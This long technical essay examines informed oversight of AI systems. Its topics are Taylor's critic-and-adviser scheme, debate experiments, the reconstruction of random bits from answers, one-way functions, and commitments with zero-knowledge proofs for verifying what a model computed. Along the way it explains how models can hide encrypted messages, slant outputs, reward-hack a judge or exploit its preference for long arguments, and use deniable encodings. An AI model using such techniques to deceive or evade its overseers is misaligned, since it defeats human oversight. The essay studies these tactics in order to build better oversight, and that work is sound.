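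Many faults also leave nothing for the critic to check. An actor might slightly slant every sentence of a summary, and the adviser might see in the actor's internal state that the slant served some purpose. But the adviser's word alone is no evidence, because the misinformer can make the same claim about a human's summary. The adviser could quote the trace, but the critic would have to know that the excerpt came from the real run. If the critic sees enough of the trace to confirm this, the earlier problem returns. So the scheme works best for faults that the critic can confirm from the answer and from things outside the run, such as a published novel or a public key. Free-form messages remove the need to fix a report format in advance, but the critic still has to be able to check them.

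The misinformer can also exploit the limits of checking. When a human wrote the answer, the misinformer could send a list of faint resemblances to some novel that is too long for the critic to go through, and the adviser might not know which ones are false. Researchers who study debates between AI systems call this the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can efficiently produce an argument that its opponent can't efficiently refute.

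*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and a debater says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. An opponent who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding an error. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error is enough to overturn it, and the opponent may have to check all 50. The paper's protocol lets the opponent win by showing that an argument is this fragile.

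Taylor's critic could follow the same rule and ignore any accusation that would fail if one detail were wrong, but it would then ignore some true accusations too. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol for this class of problems can do substantially better if it treats the judge's verdicts as a black box, so some loss of this kind looks hard to avoid.

### Evidence from related games

Taylor's post was short and reported no experiments, and no later test of the four-agent scheme seems to exist. Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* outlines an experiment on the wider problem. In it, an agent must remove a sensitive variable from some data but has an incentive to keep it there in a form that only the agent can read. The agent gives the overseer a copy of its decoding network and chooses how much noise to add to the copy. The design has no adviser or misinformer,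 and Saunders gave no results.

Several later systems pair a helpful agent with a hostile one. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), a classifier called Arthur sees only selected features of an input, such as parts of an image. Merlin selects features that lead to the right label, Morgana selects features that mislead, and Arthur may answer "Don't know!". *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) summarises the resulting guarantee. If even an optimal Arthur and Morgana almost never disagree with Merlin, then Merlin's features determine the label for almost all inputs. So if a hostile agent tries hard to mislead Arthur and fails, that is good evidence that the helpful agent's messages are reliable. Reliability wouldn't be enough for Taylor's purposes, because a full trace passes the same test. It reliably identifies the author but doesn't show whether the answer has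 a fault worth punishing.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) trains a helpful model to write convincing correct solutions and a sneaky one to write convincing solutions with subtle errors, while a verifier learns to tell them apart. The experimenters also trained separate sneaky models that shared no weights with the helpful one, to test whether the verifier could withstand attacks it had not seen in training. A test of Taylor's scheme would need a similar check, since a critic trained against only one misinformer might have learned to recognize only that misinformer's patterns.

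The best-known related method is AI safety via debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, and a human or a weaker model decides who is right. Results were still mixed in 2026, when *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues) found that reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most of the weaker models tested showed no comparable gain.

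For Taylor's scheme, the most relevant finding is that judges don't always check what they are told. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved coding and logic problems, a second agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The second model's arguments helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the second model was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and once the judge had an argument to read, it checked solutions much less often and summarised the objections instead. The misinformer could easily mislead a critic that did this in Taylor's scheme. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that Taylor's critic would also need an adviser that knows something it doesn't, and would need to verify what it is told. The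 adviser's view of the actor's internal state should meet the first condition.

Training can also teach debaters to manipulate the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the solver learned to win approval for wrong answers and its accuracy fell. Adding criticism largely prevented this and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. But in early runs without a word limit, the criticisms grew much longer and won almost every round because the judge favoured long arguments, so Kenton and colleagues had to cap them at 150 words.

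Their judge stayed fixed throughout training, whereas Taylor's critic keeps learning and could in principle stop favouring length. But the critic's two advisers would also keep learning, and one of them would always be searching for another weakness.

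## When can random choices be reconstructed from an answer?

Taylor's four-agent scheme penalises an actor if the misinformer can't forge random bits for a human's answer. How serious this is depends on how many useful programs allow such forgery.

A program A is reversible if some efficient procedure takes the input x and an answer y and returns random bits that could have produced y, with the same probabilities as in real runs that produce y. If the program uses fair coin flips, the procedure must be equally likely to return each string r for which A(x, r) = y. Finding one such string isn't enough, because a forger who always used the same one would soon be detected.

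One slow procedure that works for any program is to run it on fresh random bits until it answers y, then keep the bits from that run. These bits have exactly the right distribution, but finding them takes 1/P(y) runs on average, where P(y) is the probability that the program answers y. This is feasible for a yes-or-no answer but not for a page of text, so a program with long answers is reversible only if there is a faster method.

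### Copying, XOR and a one-way function

Take a program that draws 100 random bits and prints them. To forge its random bits, one copies the answer.

Another program draws two bits and prints their XOR, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. If the answer is 0, the bits were 00 or 11, so the forger flips a coin to choose between them. Even an observer with unlimited computing power can't tell from the answer which pair the program drew.

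A program that draws 100 random bits and prints their SHA-256 hash isn't reversible. Almost certainly only one 100-bit string gives that hash, but no forger can feasibly find it.

If a program is reversible, an overseer who has the program, the input and the answer can make up random bits that are as good as the real ones. Seeing the real bits then conveys no knowledge in Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff's sense, though it still conveys information about what physically happened in this run. In the earlier example, the program copies a proverb on heads and composes one on tails, and the answer makes copying 75% likely. A made-up trace would show heads 75% of the time however the coin actually landed, so the overseer can't tell from it whether the program copied. The overseer also can't make up suitable bits without the input. For example, someone who knows the true number of ill people in a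 survey can reconstruct the noise behind the published figure, but other readers can't.

### Why variational autoencoders need reversible programs

Kingma and Welling described variational autoencoders in 2013. This method trains a system without a critic, by showing it a human's answer and scoring it on the probability that it would have given the same answer. Arbital calls this approach retrodiction, because the system must show in hindsight that the answer was likely.

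That probability is a sum over all the random strings that could have led to the answer, which is usually far too many to add up. A variational autoencoder therefore trains a second network, the encoder, to look at the answer y and propose a distribution q over random strings that might have produced it. The score is

E[log₂ P(y | r)] − E[log₂ (q(r) / P(r))],

where E averages over strings r from q, and P(r) is the probability of r in an ordinary run. The score is never above log₂ P(y), and it reaches that value only if q is the true distribution of r given y. In other words, the system gets full credit only if the encoder reverses the program.

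For the XOR program, each answer has probability 1/2, so the best possible score is −1. An encoder achieves this if it chooses evenly between 00 and 11 when the answer is 0. An encoder that always proposes 00 in that case scores −2, so proposing a single valid string instead of sampling lowers the score by one bit.

The loss is much larger with a one-way function. Suppose the human answers are SHA-256 values of random 100-bit passwords, and the system generates its own answers in the same way. It imitates the human perfectly and should score −100. But the encoder can't find the password, and no other string can produce the right answer, so the score is minus infinity. A system that prints 256 coin flips scores −256, so training will favor it. An actor trained against a critic avoids this problem because, as Taylor and colleagues note, it can in principle use any algorithm to imitate the human.

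Arbital lists "no steganography problem", meaning no trouble with hidden messages, as one benefit of the restriction. The system gets credit only for the probability it gives to human cat pictures, so it gets none for hiding encrypted messages in its own. To score well, such a system would have to explain the random low-order bits of a human's picture as an encrypted message, which it generally can't do.

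However, Arbital points out that nobody has shown that everything that can be imitated efficiently can also be retrodicted efficiently. The scores are also hard to interpret. A score of −200 for a paragraph may be excellent or poor, depending on how unpredictable the human is, whereas a critic can see that a Sudoku grid is wrong.

### Learning to run a model backwards

An encoder has to go from the answer to the random bits. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) proposed learning to do this one step at a time. In one of its examples, a model of vision, the light falling on a surface and the surface's reflectance together determine its luminance, which a noisy sensor measures. Running this model backwards means guessing the luminance from the measurement, then one of the two causes from the luminance, and then the other cause from the luminance and the cause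 already guessed.

Each backward step is a stochastic inverse, a probability distribution over causes given effects. The simplest way to learn one is to run the model forwards many times and count how often each cause occurred with each effect. Stuhlmüller and colleagues proved that these estimates converge to the correct probabilities as the number of runs grows.

The theorem doesn't specify how many runs are needed. For the XOR program, a few dozen are plenty. For a SHA-256 value, counting helps only if an earlier run produced the same value, which takes around 2¹⁰⁰ runs. Breaking the function into small steps doesn't solve this problem, because a backward step may depend on nearly everything computed after it.

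The experiments also had difficulty with strict dependencies between variables. In a network of 120 yes-or-no variables, the learned inverses proposed new values for up to 20 variables at once, and a standard sampling method accepted or rejected each proposal. With little training, the method rejected so many proposals that it was slower than redrawing one variable at a time, but with more training it was faster. Stuhlmüller and colleagues then tried 216 networks from a competition. The inverses often helped, but in networks where most variables strictly determined others, even collecting good training data was difficult. The researchers could partly overcome this by loosening the dependencies and then tightening them in stages. But every step in a one-way function is strict, and a loosened version gives little guidance about the original.

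### Rewarding entropy

Another of Taylor's proposals for informed oversight also came up against reversibility. In *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective*, Taylor starts from the observation that many answers may look equally good to the overseer, so the system can pick a bad one among them at no cost. The remedy is to reward the system for the entropy of its answers as well as for their quality. If d is the distribution the system's answers come from, the reward is

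E[score(y)] + λ H(d),

where λ sets the weight of the entropy. There is now a single best distribution, which gives each answer a probability proportional to 2^(score(y)/λ). The system has to spread its choices over all the good-looking answers instead of settling on one.

Rewarding entropy at λ per bit seems well suited to Arbital's forbidden strings, which are those equal to O(111x) for some short x. The overseer must give every 256-bit string the same score, but a system that flips 256 coins earns 256λ for entropy, while one that picks a random 100-bit x and prints O(111x) earns only 100λ.

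Christiano's main objection was that someone has to measure the entropy during training. The natural way is to train another model to predict the system's answers, and to reward the system more for answers to which the predictor gives a low probability. But the forbidden strings look random, so the predictor can do no better than give every string the probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. The cheating system would therefore also score 256 bits.

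He also doubted that the best distribution would always be a good one. Suppose 1,000 sound plans and a million plans with a subtle flaw all look equally good to the overseer. The entropy reward makes the system choose evenly among them, so its plan is flawed 99.9% of the time. Good plans may well be rarer than flawed ones, since a plan with a bug in one step can vary a lot in its other steps. Taylor agreed that someone would have to design the problem so that the best distribution was also desirable.

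To solve the measurement problem, Taylor suggested having the system output its own probabilities. It outputs the probability that its first bit is 1, receives the sampled bit, then does the same for the second bit, and so on. Adding up log₂ 1/p over the sampled bits, where p is the probability the system gave to the value that came up, gives an estimate of the entropy. More generally, one could build programs only from steps that lose no information, such as weighted coin flips and invertible functions.

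Christiano replied that one must then be able to recover such a program's entire computation from its output, which might be "dodging the hard cases". Taylor then proposed letting the program keep "garbage", extra bits that aren't part of the answer but make it possible to reconstruct the run. A program could inflate its entropy by adding random garbage, so Taylor would deduct one bit for every garbage bit. The table shows the results for the three small programs.

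| Program | Random bits drawn | Garbage bits needed | Entropy credited | True entropy of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prints 100 random bits | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Prints the XOR of two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prints the SHA-256 value of 100 bits | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

For XOR, the garbage can be either of the two input bits. That bit is random even to someone who knows the answer, so the entropy it adds cancels the charge for including it. For SHA-256, the garbage has to contain the input. The answer already determines that input, so the garbage adds no entropy to offset its 100-bit charge. If the forger could search a trillion candidates, the program could leave out about 40 bits of garbage, but it would still be 60 bits short. Christiano pointed out that the credit always falls short by the length of the hint needed to invert the function. Taylor agreed and conceded that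 the proposal "won't work for that example".

The shortfall is desirable when a system uses the one-way function to cheat, as with the forbidden strings. But Arbital also describes a version of the problem in which the overseer wants a string of the form O(111x), and there the shortfall would penalize a system for producing one.

### If one-way functions exist, some programs aren't reversible

Cryptographers have a name for functions that defeat the forger. Berman, Haitner and Tentes (2021), in *Coin Flipping of Any Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions*, give the standard definitions. A function f is one-way if every efficient algorithm that receives f(r), for a random n-bit r, has only a negligible chance of finding any string with that output. It is distributionally one-way if there is a polynomial p such that, for every efficient algorithm B and all large enough n, the pairs

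(r, f(r)) and (B(f(r)), f(r))

are at least 1/p(n) apart in statistical distance. (Statistical distance is the biggest difference in probability that any test, however slow, can find between two distributions.) B plays the forger here, so a program isn't reversible if the function from its random bits to its answer is distributionally one-way.

Every one-way function is distributionally one-way, but a distributionally one-way function may not be one-way. Let π be a one-way permutation of the n-bit strings. A program flips a coin and draws a random string s, then prints s on tails and π(s) on heads. It is easy to find one explanation for an answer y, since the coin may have come up tails with s = y. But the coin comes up heads in half of real runs, and forging a heads trace for y requires inverting π. If every forged trace shows tails, a critic given equal numbers of real and forged traces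 can guess "real" on heads and "forged" on tails and be right 75% of the time.

Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved in 1989, without further assumptions, that if distributionally one-way functions exist, then so do one-way functions. *Statistical Zero Knowledge and quantum one-way functions* outlines the construction, which combines a distributionally one-way function f with a random hash function h. On input r, the new function outputs f(r), h and h(r). If h has slightly more possible values than there are strings with the output f(r), nearly all of those strings get different values. Someone who could invert the new function could then pick a value at random, find a string with that value, and so sample almost evenly from the strings with the output f(r).

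The theorem's contrapositive is that if there were no one-way functions, every efficiently computable function would have an efficient forger, accurate to within 1/p(n) for any chosen polynomial p. The guarantee covers infinitely many input sizes n, but not necessarily all, and those it covers might be far apart. With the same caveat, *Computational Two-Party Correlation* (2021) states that either one can turn the function into a one-way function or it has an efficient inverter.

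An overseer therefore can't have both secret seeds and a guarantee that every program is reversible. As Berman and colleagues note, one-way functions exist if and only if secure pseudorandom generators do, and the same is true of commitments, which hide a value and fix it until someone reveals it. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but anyone who relies on a short secret seed already assumes they do, and so must accept that some programs are irreversible.

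### Replacing a program with a reversible one

If a program's random choices can't be efficiently reconstructed from its answers, it may still have a substitute that allows this. In *On Invertible Sampling and Adaptive Security* (2010), Ishai, Kumarasubramanian and colleagues asked whether every efficient randomised program A has a counterpart B that meets two conditions. No efficient test can tell B's answers from A's, and one can efficiently forge random bits that would explain a given answer from B. They named the claim that such a B always exists the "invertible sampling hypothesis".

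The substitute is sometimes obvious. If A stretches an n-bit seed into 2n random-looking bits, B can flip 2n coins and print the results. A variational autoencoder makes the same swap when it replaces hashed passwords with coin flips, and no efficient critic would detect the change. If the hypothesis were true, an actor could always switch to a reversible program without any loss that such a critic can detect.

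Random bits are harder to forge for a program that picks two large random primes and prints their product, as software does when it creates an RSA encryption key. The bits reveal the primes, so forging them from the product means factoring it. A substitute program would have to print numbers that look like such products, but its random bits must not reveal the factors. Ishai and colleagues listed this as an open problem.

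They also proved that the hypothesis is false if there exist both a non-interactive zero-knowledge proof system, in which the prover sends a single message, and a knowledge one-way function. A knowledge one-way function is a one-way function f whose outputs nobody can produce without in some sense knowing an input that gives them. Formally, for every efficient program that produces outputs of f, there is an efficient extractor that reads the program's random bits and computes a matching input.

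The counterexample is a program A that picks a random x and prints f(x), where f is a one-way function, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the printed value is a genuine output of f. Suppose A had a reversible substitute B. An attacker could take one of A's answers, forge random bits that would make B print it, and run B's extractor on those bits to recover x, so f wouldn't be one-way. The proof ensures that B's answers contain genuine outputs of f, as the extractor requires, and because it is zero-knowledge, it doesn't help the attacker find x.

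This is good evidence against the hypothesis but not a refutation, because assuming that a knowledge one-way function exists is stronger than assuming that an ordinary one does. *On Pseudorandom Encodings*, by Agrikola, Couteau and colleagues, later showed how the answer depends on the conditions. If a trusted party publishes a common string in advance, and if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, then every efficient program has a reversible substitute. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs went in. The 2010 argument fails here because the common string can contain a scrambled program that uses a secret x without revealing it. Without the common string, some programs have no substitute that withstands tests with unlimited computing power, assuming that a lattice problem called learning with errors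 is hard even for algorithms that take nearly exponential time.

Reversibility also makes it harder for an overseer to prove that someone sent a hidden message. Agrikola and colleagues prove that a program has a reversible substitute exactly when one can encode its answers as random-looking strings and decode them again. Such encodings let a sender hide a message in ordinary-looking data. Even someone who decodes the message can't show that the sender put it there, because innocent data would decode to something just as plausible.

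Some people want this deniability. Hanzlik and Kluczniak's *Explainable Arguments* describes proofs for which anyone who holds a valid secret can compute random bits that would have led to the same proof. A whistleblower could then prove membership of a group without identifying themselves, even if the authorities later seized the computer and recovered its random bits. Such proofs require very strong tools. The paper shows that combining one-way functions with a one-message version that even a dishonest prover can't undermine would give witness encryption, which locks a message so that only someone with the solution to a given puzzle can read it.

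### Forging the random numbers behind a token

Forging is easy when a language model shows all of its text. Suppose the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and picks one using an 8-bit random number u between 0 and 255.

| Token | Probability | Values of u that select it | Bits of u revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 to 127 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 128 to 204 | 1.7 |
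| C | 0.2 | 205 to 255 | 2.3 |

If the answer contains token B, u was one of 77 equally likely values, and a forger picks one of them at random. The token reveals log₂(256/77), or about 1.7, of u's 8 bits, and the other 6.3 stay hidden from everyone.

A token from this distribution reveals about 1.5 random bits on average, so an answer of 1,000 such tokens reveals around 1,500 of the 8,000 bits used. Rerunning the model until it wrote the same text would take about 2¹⁵⁰⁰ attempts. But a forger who has the model can feed it the text once, read off the probabilities at each position, and pick a u that would produce each token. The forged numbers have exactly the right distribution, so no one could distinguish them from real ones, even with unlimited computing power. The same is true for Gumbel-max sampling, another common method.

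Forging fails if the model could not have written the text. With 8-bit random numbers, a token with a probability of 0.001 may have no value of the random number u that selects it, and a human-written answer may well contain such a token. Longer random numbers mostly remove this obstacle to forging.

Reconstruction also fails if the software stretches all its random numbers from a 256-bit seed and the trace has to include that seed. The forged numbers almost certainly don't come from any seed, and finding a seed that fits the text would require breaking the generator. So a model that is reversible when it draws fresh random bits becomes irreversible when it runs from a seed. This suggests an easy fix for one weakness of Taylor's scheme, which is to have the actor draw 8,000 fresh bits instead. The adviser then has no seed to reveal, and no efficient critic can distinguish the actor's answers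 from those generated with a seed.

### Hidden reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user may see only the answer. The forger then has to account for the random numbers behind the reasoning as well. Those numbers are easy to forge once the reasoning is known, so the difficulty is in finding reasoning z that plausibly led from the question x to the answer y. It has to come from the distribution

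P(z | x, y) = P(z | x) P(y | x, z) / P(y | x),

which favours reasoning that the model was likely to write and that was likely to end in y.

Rerunning the model still works for short answers. If it answers "yes" 30% of the time, three or four runs will usually produce suitable reasoning. If it solves a hard mathematics problem in one run out of 10,000, the forger needs about 10,000 runs. For an answer of several paragraphs, the model would almost never produce the same wording again. For some answers, no efficient method exists. If someone asks for a number that is hard to factor, a model with a calculator could pick two large primes in its hidden reasoning and reply with their product, and reconstructing that reasoning would require factoring the number.

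Researchers who train reasoning models also face this inference problem. In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) treat the reasoning as the hidden variable of a variational autoencoder. A second model sees the question and a correct answer and learns to write reasoning that connects them. To train it, Zhou and colleagues have the original model reason without seeing the answer, then give more weight to reasoning that tends to lead to the correct answer. This is close to how Stuhlmüller and colleagues learned their inverses from forward runs, and it has the same weakness. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) points out that reasoning written without the answer may fail to reach it when the question is too hard for the model.

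It is also hard to check whether the second model's reasoning is plausible. The check would compare the original model's probability of writing it with the second model's. But if the two models differ by 1% per token, always in the same direction, the probabilities differ by a factor of about 4 × 10²¹ over 5,000 tokens. Zhou and colleagues found the ratio of these probabilities too erratic to train with and used a per-token average instead, which introduces some bias. That bias is acceptable for improving a model's accuracy, but a forger needs the correct probabilities.

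Reasoning that a model writes backwards from an answer can also show signs of how it was written. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) measures how strongly a visible answer shapes the wording, course and probabilities of the reasoning. Telling the model not to use the answer backfired, and the answer kept influencing the text. Having the model plan an abstract outline first worked better. A critic could learn to spot such signs, although a misinformer that trained against the critic would presumably learn to hide some of them.

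The simplest way to make a reasoning model reversible is to publish its reasoning with the answer. Taylor and colleagues asked whether adding suitable information could make irreversible tasks reversible. Publishing the reasoning does so here, because every token is then visible and its random number is easy to forge. But 5,000 tokens of reasoning at 1.5 bits each would disclose about 7,500 bits of physical information. In imitation training, the humans would also have to write down their reasoning, because otherwise the critic could easily tell them from the actor.

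## How can a model prove what it computed from random bits it keeps secret?

Publishing a model's hidden reasoning makes its random numbers easy to forge and discloses thousands of bits of physical information. With cryptography, the operator (whoever runs the model) can avoid disclosing anything about the random bits beyond what the answer already reveals. Before the run, the operator seals the random bits with a commitment. Afterwards, the operator gives a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed bits lead to the published answer. Neither the commitment nor the proof ensures that the operator drew the bits fairly. That takes a separate procedure, so we assume for now that the draw was fair.

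### Sealing a value

Goethe once tried to find out how much a publisher would pay for one of his poems. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) retells this story and shows how a seller can run such a sale without a lawyer.

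The seller can use a commitment instead. A commitment is hiding if nobody can learn the sealed value before the committer opens it, and binding if the committer can't open it to any other value.

Canetti and colleagues use a simple scheme for sealing one bit. It works with remainders after division by a large prime q. Everyone knows two random numbers, g and h. The committer picks a random exponent ρ and publishes the commitment C, which is g^ρ to seal a 0 or h^ρ to seal a 1. To open the commitment, the committer reveals the bit and ρ, so that anyone can recompute C.

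In a toy version with q = 23, g = 2 and h = 3, the powers of g and h repeat after p = 11 steps. Sealing a 0 with ρ = 5 gives 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. Sealing a 1 with ρ = 2 also gives 9, because 3² = 9. Every sealed value is equally likely to come from a 0 or a 1, so even an observer with unlimited computing power can't tell which was sealed.

With primes hundreds of digits long, the other exponent still exists, but the committer has no feasible way to find it. Anyone who knew both exponents could work out which power of g equals h. Finding that power is the discrete logarithm problem, and much of internet security relies on it being hard. Someone with a large quantum computer could solve it and then open old commitments to either value, but the commitments would still hide their contents.

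*Advanced Crypto* (Block, 2026) describes a scheme with the opposite strengths. Suppose the receiver sends a random 384-bit string s. The committer picks a secret 128-bit key k, stretches it to 384 bits with a pseudorandom generator G, and sends G(k) to seal a 0 or G(k) XOR s to seal a 1. Both look random to any efficient observer, although one with unlimited computing power could try every key. To open the same message as both 0 and 1, the committer would need two keys whose stretched versions differ by exactly s. There are 2²⁵⁶ pairs of keys and 2³⁸⁴ possible strings s, so the chance that such a pair exists is at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

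No scheme can guarantee both secrecy and protection against cheating when computing power is unlimited. If a sealed value could equally well contain a 0 or a 1, a committer with enough computing power can find a way to open it as either. An operator who wants its random bits to stay secret for decades would therefore prefer the scheme with g and h, while an overseer who mainly fears cheating would prefer Block's.

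### Proving that a route exists

A zero-knowledge proof can build on commitments. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1987) gives an example using a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a round trip along a network's links that visits every point exactly once. Such a trip can be extremely hard to find, but anyone can check one. Suppose a prover knows one through a network of 10 points and wants to convince a verifier of this without giving any hint of the route. The prover and verifier repeat the following round.

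1. The prover shuffles the points and gives them new labels. It seals the original name of each point, and for each pair of points it seals a 1 if a link joins them and a 0 otherwise. This makes 10 + 45 = 55 commitments.
2. The verifier flips a coin and asks to see either the whole network or the trip.
3. If the verifier asks for the network, the prover opens all 55 commitments, and the verifier checks that they describe the original network. If the verifier asks for the trip, the prover opens only the 10 links that make it up, and the verifier checks that they are all 1s and form a single loop through all 10 labels.

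A prover who knows a trip can always answer either request. This property is called completeness.

Soundness means that a prover can't convince the verifier of something false, except with a small probability. If the network has no such trip, a prover that seals the real network fails when the verifier asks for the trip, and a prover that seals some other network that has one fails when the verifier asks for the network. Because the commitments are binding, the prover can't change what it sealed after it learns the request. It therefore gets through a round with probability at most 1/2, and through k rounds with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a trillion for 40 rounds.

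Blum's protocol needs far fewer rounds than an earlier one based on three-colouring a network. In each round of the earlier protocol, the prover seals a colouring and the verifier checks that the two ends of one link have different colours. In a network with 1,000 links, a cheating prover's colouring may have only one link whose ends share a colour, so the verifier would need about 28,000 rounds to reach the same confidence.

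### The simulator

The verifier seems to learn nothing about the route. When it asks for the network, it sees a random shuffle of the network it already has, and when it asks for the trip, it sees a random loop. But a verifier might choose its requests by studying the commitments instead of flipping a coin. To show that no such strategy reveals the route, cryptographers use a simulator, an efficient program that doesn't know the route yet produces conversations that no efficient test can distinguish from real ones.

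In Blum's protocol, the simulator starts each round by guessing which request the verifier will make. If it guesses "network", it seals a shuffled copy of the real network. If it guesses "trip", it seals a random loop and nothing else. It then runs the verifier's program to see which request it makes. If the guess was right, the simulator can answer; otherwise, it resets the verifier to the start of the round and tries again. The commitments hide their contents, so the guess is right about half the time, and 40 rounds take about 80 tries.

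The verifier could run this simulator itself, so talking to the prover does not let it efficiently compute anything it could not have computed alone. This is what Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff meant by a conversation that conveys no knowledge.

The simulator can produce convincing conversations without knowing a trip because it can reset the verifier, which a real prover can't do. Because anyone could make up such a conversation, a recording of one convinces nobody else, which explains the title of Blum's paper.

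It also matters that the rounds run one at a time. If the prover sent all 40 sealed networks at once, this simulator would have to guess all 40 requests together, which would take about a trillion tries. Blum did not know how to prove that this faster version leaks nothing.

Many practical systems use the Fiat–Shamir transform to do without a live verifier. The prover hashes its own messages and uses the result in place of the verifier's coin flips. Canetti and colleagues explain that the prover can't know these bits before it has written the messages. A recording of the proof can then convince other people. But a cheating prover can retry in private until the hash gives bits that let it cheat. With 40 rounds, that takes about a trillion tries, which is feasible, so 40 rounds are no longer enough. With 128 rounds, it would take about 2¹²⁸ tries.

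"Zero-knowledge" also covers roughly 24 different guarantees, by Block's count. Block notes that people who use the term often promise secrecy only against a verifier that follows the rules. An operator whose overseer might try to extract the random bits needs a stronger guarantee that holds whatever the verifier does.

### From one puzzle to any computation

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson proved in 1986 that if one-way functions exist, every NP statement has a zero-knowledge proof. An NP statement is one that an efficient checker can confirm when given the right data, called a witness. For example, the witness for "this Sudoku can be completed" is the completed grid.

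The proof has two main steps. First, one-way functions are enough to build pseudorandom generators, which are enough to build Block's commitments. Second, the prover can efficiently translate any NP statement into a network that has a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when the statement is true, and translate the witness into that cycle. The prover can then use Blum's protocol. This method relies on one-way functions, which cause problems for Taylor's four-agent scheme because they make some programs irreversible.

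The theorem doesn't help with statements that have no known short witness, such as the claim that a string is not one of Arbital's forbidden ones.

### Proving one of two things

Translating a long computation into a network would be clumsy. A more direct method relies on proving that at least one of two statements is true without revealing which.

Suppose a prover using the scheme with g and h wants to show that a sealed value C contains a 0. It must show that it knows an exponent ρ such that C = g^ρ. It could do so as follows, with all arithmetic on exponents modulo p.

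1. The prover picks a random t and sends a = g^t.
2. The verifier sends a random number c.
3. The prover replies with z = t + cρ.
4. The verifier checks that g^z = a·C^c.

The random t masks ρ in the reply. A prover who doesn't know ρ will almost certainly fail unless it can predict c. If it can, it can do what a simulator does, which is to pick z at random and then set a = g^z / C^c, so that the check always passes.

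Suppose the prover has two sealed values, C₁ and C₂, and wants to show that at least one contains a 0. It gives a proof for each, but the verifier sends only one number c, which the prover may split into c₁ + c₂ however it likes. If the prover knows only the exponent for C₁, it picks c₂ before seeing c and forges the proof for C₂ by working backwards. When c arrives, c₁ must be c − c₂, so the prover has to answer honestly for C₁. Both proofs pass, and the verifier can't tell which one is forged. A prover that knows neither exponent would have to forge both, and would fail unless its two choices happened to add up to c.

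Canetti and colleagues credit this technique to a 1994 paper by Ronald Cramer and colleagues, and extend it to more complicated combinations, which are enough to check any computation. The prover seals every intermediate bit and shows that each small step is correct. For example, suppose it adds two secret numbers in binary and publishes the sum. Each place involves a digit from each number, a carry coming in and a carry going out. These four bits have 16 possible patterns, but only four are valid once the digit of the sum is known. The prover shows that its four sealed bits match one of the valid patterns, without revealing which.

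### Commit, answer, prove

An operator can now combine the two tools.

1. Before the question arrives, it commits to the model's weights W (the numbers a neural network learns in training) and to a random string r.
2. It receives the question x, runs the model and publishes the answer y.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows a W and an r that open the commitments and satisfy A(W, x, r) = y, where A is the publicly known procedure for running the model.

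The commitment to r is essential because it ties the proof to the bits that the operator fixed beforehand. Without it, the operator could prove only that some random bits lead to y. That would show almost nothing, because a language model gives nearly every text at least a tiny probability.

The operator must also prove that it *knows* a suitable W and r, not just that they exist. With the g and h scheme, every commitment could be opened as either bit, so a suitable opening exists for any commitments. A cheating operator doesn't know the exponent it would need to open a bit the wrong way.

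Canetti and colleagues apply this approach to selling. In one of their examples, a seller has a secret price s, say 32, and the buyer pays 128 with probability 32/128 and nothing otherwise. The buyer pays 32 on average but sees only the actual payment. The seller proves that the payment follows from the sealed price and a sealed random number without revealing either. The price corresponds to the model's weights, and the payment to its answer.

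The same method works for the token chosen with an 8-bit random number u, where values from 128 to 204 select token B. The operator seals each bit of u separately. All values in this range start with a 1, so the operator can open the first bit. The operator must then show that u is at most 204, which is 11001100 in binary. This holds if, for each place where 204 has a 0, u has a 0 either there or at some earlier place where 204 has a 1. For instance, 150 is 10010110, and the 0 in its second place satisfies all four conditions. The operator gives an either-or proof for each condition.

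The proof reveals nothing about u beyond what the token and the model's probabilities already reveal. An overseer who doesn't have the weights may not know the range. In that case, the operator also seals the range's endpoints and proves that they follow from the sealed weights.

If the model generates its random numbers from a 256-bit seed, the operator can commit to the seed cryptographically and include the generation step in the computation it proves. The overseer then learns that the numbers came from that seed, although neither the seed nor the numbers appear in the proof.

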